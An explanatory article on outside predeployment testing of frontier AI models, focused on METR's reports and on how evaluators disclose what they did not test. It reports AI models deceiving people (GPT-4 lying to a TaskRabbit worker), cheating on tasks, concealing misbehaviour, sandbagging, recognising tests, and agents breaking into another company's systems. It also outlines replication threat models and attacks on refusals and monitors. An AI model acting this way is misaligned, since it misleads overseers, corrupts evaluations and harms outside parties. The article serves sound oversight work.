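# Third-party evaluation of frontier AI models before release, and how evaluators should report what they did not test

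## What an outside evaluation before release is, and who relies on it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as any that exists at the time. GPT-4 was one when OpenAI released it in March 2023, and today the term covers the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others. Some developers, the companies that build these models, let a third-party evaluator test a new model before the public can use it. This testing is called a predeployment evaluation, and the evaluator may be a private organization or a government body. Afterwards the evaluator, the developer or both publish an account of what the tests found.

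### From training to release

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large amount of text, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. They save versions along the way, called checkpoints. Once a checkpoint is useful, the developer's staff may start working with it, sometimes long before launch. Meanwhile, the developer runs its own tests, adds safeguards and prepares a system card, its published report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards.

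Outside testing usually happens near the end of this process. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, says evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. The developer may still be changing the model, so the version evaluators receive may differ from the one the public gets. Testing this late also cannot prevent earlier harm from a model the company already uses internally. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, argued in January 2025 that this makes predeployment testing an inadequate framework for managing AI risk.

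### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A capability test measures what a model can do when someone tries hard to make it succeed. The evaluator starts from a threat model, a stated account of how a model could lead to serious harm. In the threat model for METR's early work, which TIME described in March 2024, an AI model earns money, buys computing power and uses it to run more and more copies of itself. The testers looked for the prompts that produced the best performance, gave the model helpful tools and trained it further on the component tasks. This effort is called elicitation. The software that connects a model to its tools and runs it through a long task is called the harness.

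Elicitation matters because testers learn little from a model's failure after one careless prompt, but if it fails with every advantage, they can conclude that it will probably fail without them. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, told TIME that METR would probably become less sure of such conclusions as models improved.

A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise, such as whether it lies or takes actions that nobody asked for. Apollo Research, which specialises in this area, is to examine whether OpenAI's models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions", according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Good behaviour in such a test is ambiguous because the model may have recognised that it was being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that this awareness is taking away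 developers' ability to see how models act when they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research is more hopeful, telling NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal. But he also said that it is very difficult to learn much about other settings from test results, which limits how widely that evidence applies.

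Safeguard tests check whether the protections around a model work. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes testers trying to get past a model's refusals with misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning. Other safeguards monitor the AI agents a developer runs internally. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

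Evaluators can easily mistake one of these tests for another. A model that refuses a question about a toxin can get the same score as a model that does not know the answer, so a capability tester wants a version that does not refuse. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one with restraints such as refusals removed. OpenAI also gave METR the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning text the model writes before it answers or acts.

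Developers' own policies connect capability tests to safeguard tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, a developer first checks whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. If it has, the developer then assesses whether the safeguards are good enough. So if the model is judged to be below the threshold, confidence in its safety depends heavily on the capability test and on how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities.

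### Testing a model and reviewing a developer's argument

A third-party evaluator can also review a developer's own risk assessment without using the model. In March 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, based on an unredacted copy that Anthropic provided. METR reviewed a version dated 11 February and then a revised one dated 3 March, and explained in an appendix how its two reviews differed. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the content of the March version, though perhaps not its exact wording, and promised to update its review if any changes affected its opinions. Anyone who cites such a review needs to check which version of the developer's document it covers.

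The Frontier Model Forum thinks this kind of review is good at catching circular arguments, selective use of data and overconfidence about what attackers can manage. But documents describe how a safeguard should work, which may not be how it works in practice, and a reviewer who runs no tests is unlikely to find a new way around it.

Replication, in which the evaluator reruns the developer's own tests, falls between reading and fresh testing. The Forum recommends it for results that are surprising or close to a threshold. Replication catches mistakes in how the developer ran a test, but not a test that measures the wrong thing. Only an evaluator who uses its own methods or examines the test design is likely to expose that problem. The Forum also counts it as third-party assessment when outsiders provide a developer with specialist knowledge or extra staff, though it concedes that this is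 less about checking the developer's claims.

In practice, evaluations mix these activities. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR tested the model on software tasks and received OpenAI's updated answers to a questionnaire. A conclusion that rests on those answers is only as reliable as what OpenAI told METR, even when it appears in METR's report.

### Who the evaluators are

Several of the best-known evaluators are nonprofits. METR began as ARC Evals, a project that Barnes started in 2022 after leaving OpenAI and that was part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) until December 2023. It concentrates on what models can do autonomously. Its best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which estimates how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. SecureBio tests what models can do in biology.

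METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it lists OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that have given it access and free use of their models. NPR reported that METR has disclosed that these benefits give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies. Others have called METR an auditor, a title it has resisted. Barnes wrote that METR "has not intended to claim to have audited anything" or to provide meaningful oversight.

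Governments run evaluators too. The UK AI Security Institute tests models that developers choose to submit. Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Government bodies may be able to test in classified areas where a developer lacks the data or expertise.

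The remaining evaluators are commercial firms. Scale AI worked with CAISSI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and ran it on roughly 30 frontier models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best about 67%. Models usually answered even the questions they classed as potentially dual-use. The accuracy figures measure capability and the last finding concerns safeguards, so one set of questions tested both. The consulting firm Accenture has signed up for an embedded evaluation at Anthropic, in which outsiders work inside the developer with nearly the same access as employees. Another part of Accenture's business also promotes Anthropic's tools to companies.

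### Who uses the results

The developer is the first to use the results of an outside evaluation. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of testing and fixing that continues until the developer decides whether to release the model. Governments also want the results for their own decisions. President Biden said in October 2023 that companies must share independent test results with the US government, and in September 2026 METR's president gave the Senate written testimony on AI agent incidents.

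Businesses that buy access to a model have narrower questions, which a predeployment report often does not answer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes the model's system card, states that OpenAI's bias testing focused on how the model portrayed social groups. It adds that anyone who wanted to use GPT-4 in decisions about who gets opportunities or resources would need to evaluate its performance across those groups carefully. A lender or an employer who read only that OpenAI had tested for bias would not have known that they still needed to do this evaluation.

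The public relies on the reports indirectly. Few people read them, but the claim that independent experts have tested a model appears in news coverage and political arguments, usually without the conditions of the testing.

### The GPT-4 evaluation

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before release. The testers included ARC, whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC examined whether the model could replicate itself and acquire resources without human help.

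ARC put GPT-4 in a simple loop that let the model run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. It then investigated whether this program could make more money, set up more copies of itself and make itself harder to stop, given a rented cloud computer, a small amount of money and an account for using a language model. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server and hiding traces on the current one.

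In the famous episode, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for small jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model, which had been prompted to reason out loud, wrote that it should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the solution.

ARC nevertheless found the versions it tested ineffective at autonomous replication. Those last few words are the part that travels well. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* OpenAI surrounded them with conditions:

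- ARC had several early versions of the model but not the final one, which had a longer context (it could take in more text at once) and better problem-solving. OpenAI acknowledged that these improvements bore on some of the very factors that had held the earlier versions back.
- ARC could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on the tasks in question, and OpenAI accepted that doing so might have changed the results.
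- The experiments were preliminary. ARC would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reach a reliable judgement about the model that OpenAI was releasing.

The best-known outside evaluation at the time did not show that the released version of GPT-4 could not replicate itself, and OpenAI made that clear in its report.

### From 2023 to autumn 2026

Governments and companies endorsed safety testing before the methods were ready. In November 2023, governments including those of the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which makes developers of the most powerful systems responsible for safety testing. By March 2024, fifteen companies had given the White House voluntary commitments that included testing whether new models could copy themselves. But Chris Painter, then METR's policy director, told TIME, "The evals are not ready."

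METR's list of evaluation reports gives a rough idea of the pace of outside evaluations since then. The next entry after the March 2023 work on GPT-4 is an August 2024 report on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released that May. Nine reports date from 2025, and two, on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, date from the first nine months of 2026. METR did twelve of the fifteen reports on the list in partnership with developers. The other three, on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes Qwen), involved no company. METR also began reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, with a first review in October 2025 and four more by early November 2026.

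In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and pressure for outside scrutiny grew. At the end of September, executives of six companies signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI then announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for work inside the company, and cited the accord as one reason.

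### What a reader makes of silence

If a METR report contains nothing about biological weapons, METR probably did not test for them. It chose to study autonomy partly because that takes less specialised expertise than biosecurity testing. But a reader who finds no mention of biological weapons in an evaluator's report may well assume that the evaluator checked and found nothing alarming.

If an evaluation report doesn't mention a danger, that is evidence of safety only to the extent that the evaluator would have reported the danger had it existed. To judge how strong the evidence is, a reader can compare the probability that the report would omit the danger if it were real with the probability that it would omit it if it were not. If nobody looked for the danger, both probabilities are 1, and the reader should be exactly as worried after reading the report as before. The Frontier Model Forum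 lists "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among the common flaws in arguments that a model is safe, and readers of outside evaluations can make the same mistake.

Sometimes the evaluator had little time. SecureBio agreed to five business days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reduced the scope of its assessment, and got only four. Sometimes the evaluator had no access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the UK AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. An evaluator may also have results that it cannot freely publish. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Associated Press reported that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research altogether by November 2026.

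Evaluators should report what they examined and what they did not. A scope statement identifies the claims, model versions and conditions that the evaluator examined. An untested area is a question that is relevant to the report's conclusion but on which the evaluator gathered no evidence of its own. Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern what their reports include or leave out, although several organisations have voluntarily adopted a standard. Whether readers learn of an untested area therefore depends largely on the evaluator's habits and on what the developer lets it publish.

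## A complete example: METR's report on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, and METR (2026) published *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5* the same day. The report opens with a note on independence, then sets out the claims METR examined, what it did not try to assess and the evidence it used. Anthropic also wrote a one-sentence summary of the outcome, which readers can compare with METR's text.

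The report is about AI R&D, the research and development that goes into building AI models. If a developer's models speed up this work, the developer can build better models sooner, and those may speed up the work further. At the extreme, an AI system would design and build its own successor with no human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Safeguards and outside testing might then fail to keep pace.

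### The note on independence

METR did the evaluation under an unpaid agreement for AI R&D assessment. It drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. Anthropic published that version in its system card and METR posted it on its own site, so both copies report the same assessment.

METR's sign-off means that it endorses the wording. But Anthropic could edit the text itself, not just ask METR to remove confidential details, and readers can't check which phrases Anthropic changed without the first draft. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol instead needed OpenAI's approval, though METR wrote that it had not changed any conclusions or the tone because of OpenAI's review.

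### The two claims

METR set out to assess two claims:

- **Claim A:** using Claude Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI R&D at Anthropic.
- **Claim B:** AI had already dramatically accelerated AI R&D at Anthropic while the company was developing Opus 5.5.

Claim A is about what one model would do from now on. Testers can partly assess this by giving the model hard research tasks, and METR based its evaluation mainly on the model's capabilities on long, difficult tasks. But a good score on such tasks doesn't show how much faster a company would work. Suppose AI makes half of a team's work ten times as fast and doesn't affect the other half. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 55, because the unaffected half still takes 50 days and the accelerated half takes five. The team is only about 1.8 times as fast, even though the model is excellent at half the job.

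Testing the finished Opus 5.5 can't settle claim B, because the claim is about the past and covers every AI system Anthropic's staff were using, including older models. An evaluator needs to know how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, how much computing power went into them and what the staff were using AI for, and most of that information is inside the company.

METR was collecting this kind of evidence at the time, in a separate and much deeper investigation. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. The Opus 5.5 summary came out about halfway through that period. The best evidence on claim B is in METR's November report, where METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly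 twice their earlier rate.

Both claims depend on what counts as "dramatically", and neither includes a number. Anthropic uses a similar term in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the company's capability thresholds. In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR referred to the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold and said that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). METR's questions were therefore very close to one that Anthropic had to answer under its own policy.

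### What METR did not assess

Because of that closeness, it matters that METR said its work was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR also excluded alignment, which means roughly whether a model's aims and behaviour are what its developers intend. It did not attempt to assess whether Opus 5.5 "has or does not have particular alignment properties", and it called the whole evaluation preliminary. The report puts all of this before the evidence, where even a hurried reader is likely to see it.

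METR does sometimes comment on developers' thresholds. Three months before its report on Claude Opus 5.5, it wrote that it did not believe GPT-5.6 Sol met the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's policy. It also commented on that model's behaviour, including how it cheated on tasks and concealed misbehaviour. A reader who knew the earlier report might expect the same from the later one and wrongly assume that METR had made a judgement on Anthropic's threshold.

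The alignment exclusion also affects the capability results. A model that sandbagged, meaning it deliberately performed badly on research tasks, would look less able to speed up AI R&D than it was. Sandbagging is a known problem, and METR's published MALT dataset includes examples of it and other behaviours that threaten the integrity of evaluations. Because alignment affects how far to trust the evidence for claim A, it is an untested area of METR's report and not just a separate topic.

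METR's evaluation has no bearing on Anthropic's findings about weapons and cyber capabilities. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judged that it should treat Opus 5.5 as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons, but not novel ones. It also saw no indication that the model could develop novel offensive cyber capabilities.

### Ten business days and five tasks

METR had access to the model for 10 business days through an API, which lets a tester's software send requests to a model running on the developer's computers. Ten days is more than twice what SecureBio got with GPT-6 Astra, but it is still tight for long tasks. A tester who discovers on the eighth day that a task was set up badly has two days left to fix it and run it again.

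One of METR's five tasks was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of the public competition NanoGPT Speedrun. Competitors in the original change the code that trains a small language model so that the model reaches a set level of performance as quickly as possible. This is small-scale AI research, because a competitor has to think of an improvement, write it, train the model and see whether it helped.

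The task is easy to score, which is an advantage but also makes it unlike much research, where scientists have no comparable measure of whether they have picked the right question. The competition is also public, so a model may have read about earlier competitors' tricks during training. A fast time could then come partly from memory, so a tester who wants to measure inventiveness has to look at what the model changed as well as how fast the result was.

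Another task, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), used a dataset of rated arguments to test conceptual reasoning. Researchers do a lot of this reasoning when they decide whether an explanation makes sense or an objection succeeds, often before there is an experiment to run. LMCA tests a skill that the speedrun largely misses, but its scores are harder to interpret than the speedrun's times because they depend on how good the ratings are.

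A model could be excellent at making training code faster and bad at noticing that the project rests on a mistaken argument. An overall verdict on "AI R&D capability" would hide that difference, so readers need to know which tasks an evaluator used and how the model did on each. With only five tasks, one unusual result can also change the overall verdict substantially.

Two months later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's evidence on publicly available models. The paper's full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

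### How large a gain?

On the day of release, Anthropic's announcement for customers, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), called the model "a major step up from Opus 5". In the system card, published the same day, Anthropic put the model's AI R&D capabilities "at or slightly above" those of Claude Mythos 5.1, a more capable model it had introduced three weeks earlier.

Both descriptions can be true, because they compare Opus 5.5 with different models and the first covers much more than research. The second is more useful for judging claim A. If Anthropic's researchers could already use Mythos 5.1, a slightly better model would probably not transform their work, even if it was far ahead of Opus 5.

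Even Mythos 5.1 may be the wrong comparison. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic also had unreleased models, one of which finished training in July. If staff were already working with something better, the release of Opus 5.5 would have made even less difference to them. AI R&D at Anthropic could still have been accelerating quickly because of the unreleased models, even if the answer on claim A was reassuring.

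### "Consistent with this determination"

In the executive summary of the system card, Anthropic wrote that Opus 5.5 was still far from substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers, and that its internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development". It then wrote, "External testing produced findings consistent with this determination."

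The 2× condition is met only if the doubling lasts and comes from AI rather than from, say, more computing power, so Anthropic could be speeding up a lot without meeting it. Mowshowitz notes that the same system card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. At that rate, a company makes eighteen months' worth of progress in a year. Someone who read only that there was no sustained doubling might imagine something much slower.

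Anthropic's sentence about external testing tells the reader that outsiders tested the model and that, in Anthropic's view, what they found did not contradict its conclusion. It leaves out nearly everything a reader would need to decide how much that is worth:

| | METR's summary | Anthropic's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the testing | METR | "External testing" |
| What they asked | Whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI R&D at Anthropic, and whether AI already had | Not given |
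| Access | API, 10 business days | Not given |
| Capability tests | Five tasks | Not given |
| Status of the work | Preliminary | Not given |
| Control of the text | Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off | Not given |
| Anthropic's thresholds | Not meant to verify compliance | Offers the findings as consistent with Anthropic's determination |
| Alignment | Not assessed | Not given |

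A one-sentence summary has to leave things out, and the same document did include the text METR had approved. The larger problem is the phrase "consistent with". Two statements are consistent if both can be true, so a finding can be consistent with a claim without being evidence for it.

As with silence about a danger, METR's findings support Anthropic's determination only if METR would probably have found something different had Anthropic been wrong. That may well be true for the first part of the determination. A model that could replace Anthropic's researchers would probably do extremely well on hard research tasks, so mediocre results would be evidence that it couldn't.

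Capability tests can't do much to support the 2× part, however. If the true acceleration were 2.2 times rather than 1.6, Opus 5.5 would still be the same model, and its speedrun times would probably be much the same, because the difference would lie in how Anthropic's staff worked and what else they had available. Any serious support for this part has to come from evidence about Anthropic itself, as it does for claim B.

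The sentence also appears in Anthropic's account of its Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations, where Anthropic cites outside testing alongside its own determination under the policy. METR had said that its work was not meant to verify compliance with a threshold. Citing it there is not necessarily wrong, since evidence collected for one purpose can be useful for another, but someone who read only the executive summary would reasonably think that outsiders had checked the determination.

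The customer announcement could cause a similar mistake about alignment. Anthropic wrote that external evaluators, including METR and a group called Frontier Design, had tested the model before release. In the next sentence, it called Opus 5.5 the strongest performer so far on Anthropic's own automated behavioural audit, which it described as its most comprehensive alignment test. Someone reading quickly could easily conclude that METR had vouched for the model's alignment, which METR had expressly declined to assess.

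Anthropic had used nearly the same wording in two earlier system cards. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it judged that Mythos 5 was well below its human engineers at automated AI R&D and was improving along the expected trend, and wrote that METR's testing "was consistent with this conclusion". On 1 September, in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it judged that the effect on its internal R&D was in line with current trends, and again wrote that METR's findings were "consistent with this assessment". Three weeks later, the conclusion for Opus 5.5 was about substitution and a sustained doubling, and the sentence no longer named METR.

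The conclusions differ from card to card, but the description of the outside evidence hardly changes. A reader who compared only these sentences could not tell whether or how METR's level of concern had changed between June and September.

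## Fixing and recording the scope, access and testing time

Before testing starts, the evaluator and the developer need to agree on the evaluation's aim, what the evaluator may use and how long testing will last. The published report needs to state all three, because a score obtained in ten days with only API access supports different conclusions from the same score obtained in two months with full access.

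### Starting from a claim

METR began its work on Opus 5.5 with two written claims. An evaluator that instead begins with the tests it already has may report a score that doesn't help answer anyone's question.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sorts claims by the setup they need. If the claim is that a model can or can't do something, testers should use the strongest harness and largest budget that a capable user could plausibly have. If the claim is that one model outperforms another, they should test both with the same tasks, scoring and budget, even if one would do better with a different setup. If the claim is that safeguards will hold, they have to attack as skilfully as the people the developer is worried about.

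METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, shows how a claim can determine which tests to run. METR wanted to know whether the model was a low-risk incremental improvement on GPT-5. It named two dangers: AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and AI that can acquire and keep the resources it needs to run without people, which METR calls rogue replication. Both could arise inside a company before any release, so METR asked what OpenAI's models might be able to do over the next six months. It measured the length of the software tasks the model could complete, projected the trend forward and compared the result with what each danger would require.

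The result therefore bears on whether OpenAI could safely keep developing similar models for six months. A decision about public release would also need evidence on misuse, which METR did not assess. If a report doesn't name the decision it informs, most readers will probably assume it was the release.

Sometimes outsiders can't practically run the test that a claim requires. Publishing a model's weights lets anyone train it further, so before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it needed to know whether a malicious user could fine-tune them into a serious biological or cyber threat. Few organisations outside the big developers can run such training at scale. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company did the training itself and asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI changed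 the training in response, recorded which recommendations it adopted and gave its reasons for rejecting the rest.

### The version tested and the version released

METR's dated log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how the model under test can change during an evaluation, in this case one that lasted nearly two weeks. OpenAI supplied an early checkpoint on 4 November and a newer one on 7 November. On 11 November it told METR that the newer checkpoint was final. The next day it warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November, two days after the warning.

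METR wrote that its results came from after the warning unless it clearly attributed them to an early checkpoint. Some results did come from an early checkpoint, including three of the five attempts at each of two long programming projects. Combining the checkpoints' results matters little for these projects because every attempt failed. If the early checkpoint had failed and the final one had succeeded, a combined score would have hidden the most important result.

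Other reports are vaguer about how closely the tested model matched the released one. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British government institutes, said they had jointly tested "a version of" OpenAI's o1 before deployment. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested three named models and a pre-release snapshot of a Claude model. This wording is honest, but readers also need to know what the developer changed afterwards, and usually only the developer can tell them.

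It makes sense to do the slow work on an early checkpoint and then rerun the most important tests on the final one. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of o3 received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

### What each kind of access makes possible

Because a refusal can look like ignorance, capability testers need a model with neither refusal training nor classifiers. Classifiers are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, so they can block answers even from a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse. For GPT-5, OpenAI let cyber and biosafety testers use models both with and without safety measures. Comparing the two shows how much the safeguards limited the model's answers.

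Safeguard testers need the protections turned on, though it helps if they can also turn them off one at a time. OpenAI let the UK AI Security Institute do this when the institute was looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's biological safeguards. The institute could also read the chain of thought of the models that monitor for misuse, which helped it find weaknesses faster.

Access to a model's chain of thought can change how evaluators interpret a good result. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to fail: high scores might lead developers to remove its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly. But OpenAI's playbook reports that Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised an alignment test in 52% of those samples, and in none of the comparison samples. Apollo could not have seen this from the answers alone. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025)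 says that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR decide that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and exposed many cases of cheating.

The terms of this access matter too. METR saw GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning through a connection without zero data retention, an arrangement under which the developer doesn't store what testers send. An evaluator in this position may have to choose between reading the model's reasoning and keeping its test tasks private. METR analysed visible reasoning in 81 transcripts and said it hoped to cover all its main runs in future.

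ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper bound on what a model can do, because it brings out behaviour that prompting misses. Fine-tuning is especially valuable for models that customers will be able to fine-tune themselves.

They also recommend access to log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to choose each piece of text. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand tries. A tester who collects 100 answers has about a 90% chance (0.999 to the power of 100) of never seeing it. With log-probabilities, the tester can calculate how likely that answer is even if it never appears. This works best for short answers, since a model can complete a long task in too many different ways to check.

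Testing a model in its developer's own harness helps rule out the possibility that an unsuitable harness led evaluators to underestimate it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber exercises when the harness used compaction, which preserves relevant information during long tasks. OpenAI now asks outside capability testers to run at least a baseline in its coding harness, Codex. However, Codex does not always give better results. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of less than an hour in Codex, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own harness, though the two sets of tasks were not identical.

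Rate limits, which cap how much a tester can send and receive in a given time, can severely restrict an evaluation. METR allowed the model up to 32 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt and checked 385 runs from its two main sets of tasks for cheating. If every run had used its full allowance under a hypothetical limit of one million tokens a minute, those runs would have taken more than eight days around the clock. An evaluator with an ordinary customer's limits might have to do so few runs that the result would be too uncertain to be useful.

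Some facts can't be established by testing through an API and are available only from the developer. METR sent OpenAI a checklist on 5 November and received answers to the most critical parts five days later. OpenAI said that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results, that it had shared any techniques known to improve performance drastically, and that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR wrote that it had not verified these answers and assumed they were true. Reports should present developers' answers this way.

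Internal documents can also lead to an unfavourable verdict. Anthropic supplied additional non-public material for METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), and METR concluded that the section did not adequately support Anthropic's claim of very low risk.

### Three proposed access levels

Charnock and colleagues group these items into three access levels. With black-box access, the lowest level, evaluators can send the model prompts and read its outputs but can't see its internal workings. Grey-box access adds a partial view of those workings and some ability to alter the model. White-box access covers everything, including activations (the numbers inside the model as it runs) and gradients (the signals that show how training would change it).

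| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box, with checkpoints, a helpful-only version, chain of thought and the option to turn filters off | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, and the filters' responses | Adds activations, gradients, training towards a goal the evaluator chooses, and the filters themselves |
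| Information | System prompt, outline of training topics, claims about internal results, details of safeguards | Adds settings used in deployment and detailed descriptions of internal test methods | Adds a breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts, and filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and models that pose low risk | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, especially if release depends on the results |

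The levels reflect the view that evidence should get stronger as more depends on it. Level 1 offers basic assurance and will probably expose only obvious problems. Level 2 lets evaluators measure more precisely and test safeguards harder. The case for Level 3 is that looking inside a model can reveal harmful behaviour or deliberate underperformance that prompts miss. Most of the evidence for this comes from openly available models. Charnock and colleagues note that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model.

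They match the levels to three standards in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires "appropriate" access without defining it concretely. They acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that they knew only what companies had made public. They think developers could already provide Level 2 access.

More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. Access to log-probabilities reduces the number of samples a tester needs, which helps when time is short. But a tester with only a week can make little use of a thousand pages of internal documents. Even complete training data may not expose a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour.

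Developers can also mix levels. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had several Level 1 items, but only two weeks instead of at least 20 business days. A report should list the items, because the level alone would not show this.

### How long evaluators get

The reports vary in how much they disclose about time:

| Subject | Evaluator | Stated access | Stated duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Early checkpoints and launch candidates for o3, according to OpenAI | "A relatively short time" |
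| OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Helpful-only models, safeguard prototypes, monitors' chain of thought | Ongoing, not tied to one launch |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute | Access before release | A week or less, according to Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Early and final checkpoints, some visible reasoning, answers to a checklist | Two weeks, with a dated log |
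| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Final checkpoint, "railfree" version, raw chain of thought, harness guide, answers to a questionnaire | None given |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | API | 10 business days |
| AI R&D at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | METR | Internal data and staff interviews | About 11 weeks |

OpenAI gave METR generous access to GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR's entry lists everything OpenAI provided, but not how long METR had to use it. The log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a much better example for other evaluators, because readers can see when each checkpoint arrived and how late the bug warning came.

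The European Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, build a harness for the model or repeat failed tests. They mostly use tools they already have to find obvious problems.

Too little testing time tends to make a model look weaker than it is. In September 2024, METR found that o1-mini and o1-preview did no better on its tasks than the best public model it had tested, but it could not confidently set an upper limit on their capabilities. Short testing time can also inflate scores if nobody has time to look for cheating. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR counted 14 runs as failures after finding that the model had cheated, which lowered the model's estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes.

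In April 2025, news outlets covered the short time METR had to test OpenAI's models. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported METR's statement that it had tried o3 and o4-mini only with simple harnesses and expected more effort to produce higher scores. TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time* added that METR had spent less time on o3 than on o1. It cited the Financial Times and linked the change to reports that competition was leading OpenAI to rush outside evaluations. TechTwisted is a weak source for OpenAI's motives, but METR's account of its own testing is first-hand.

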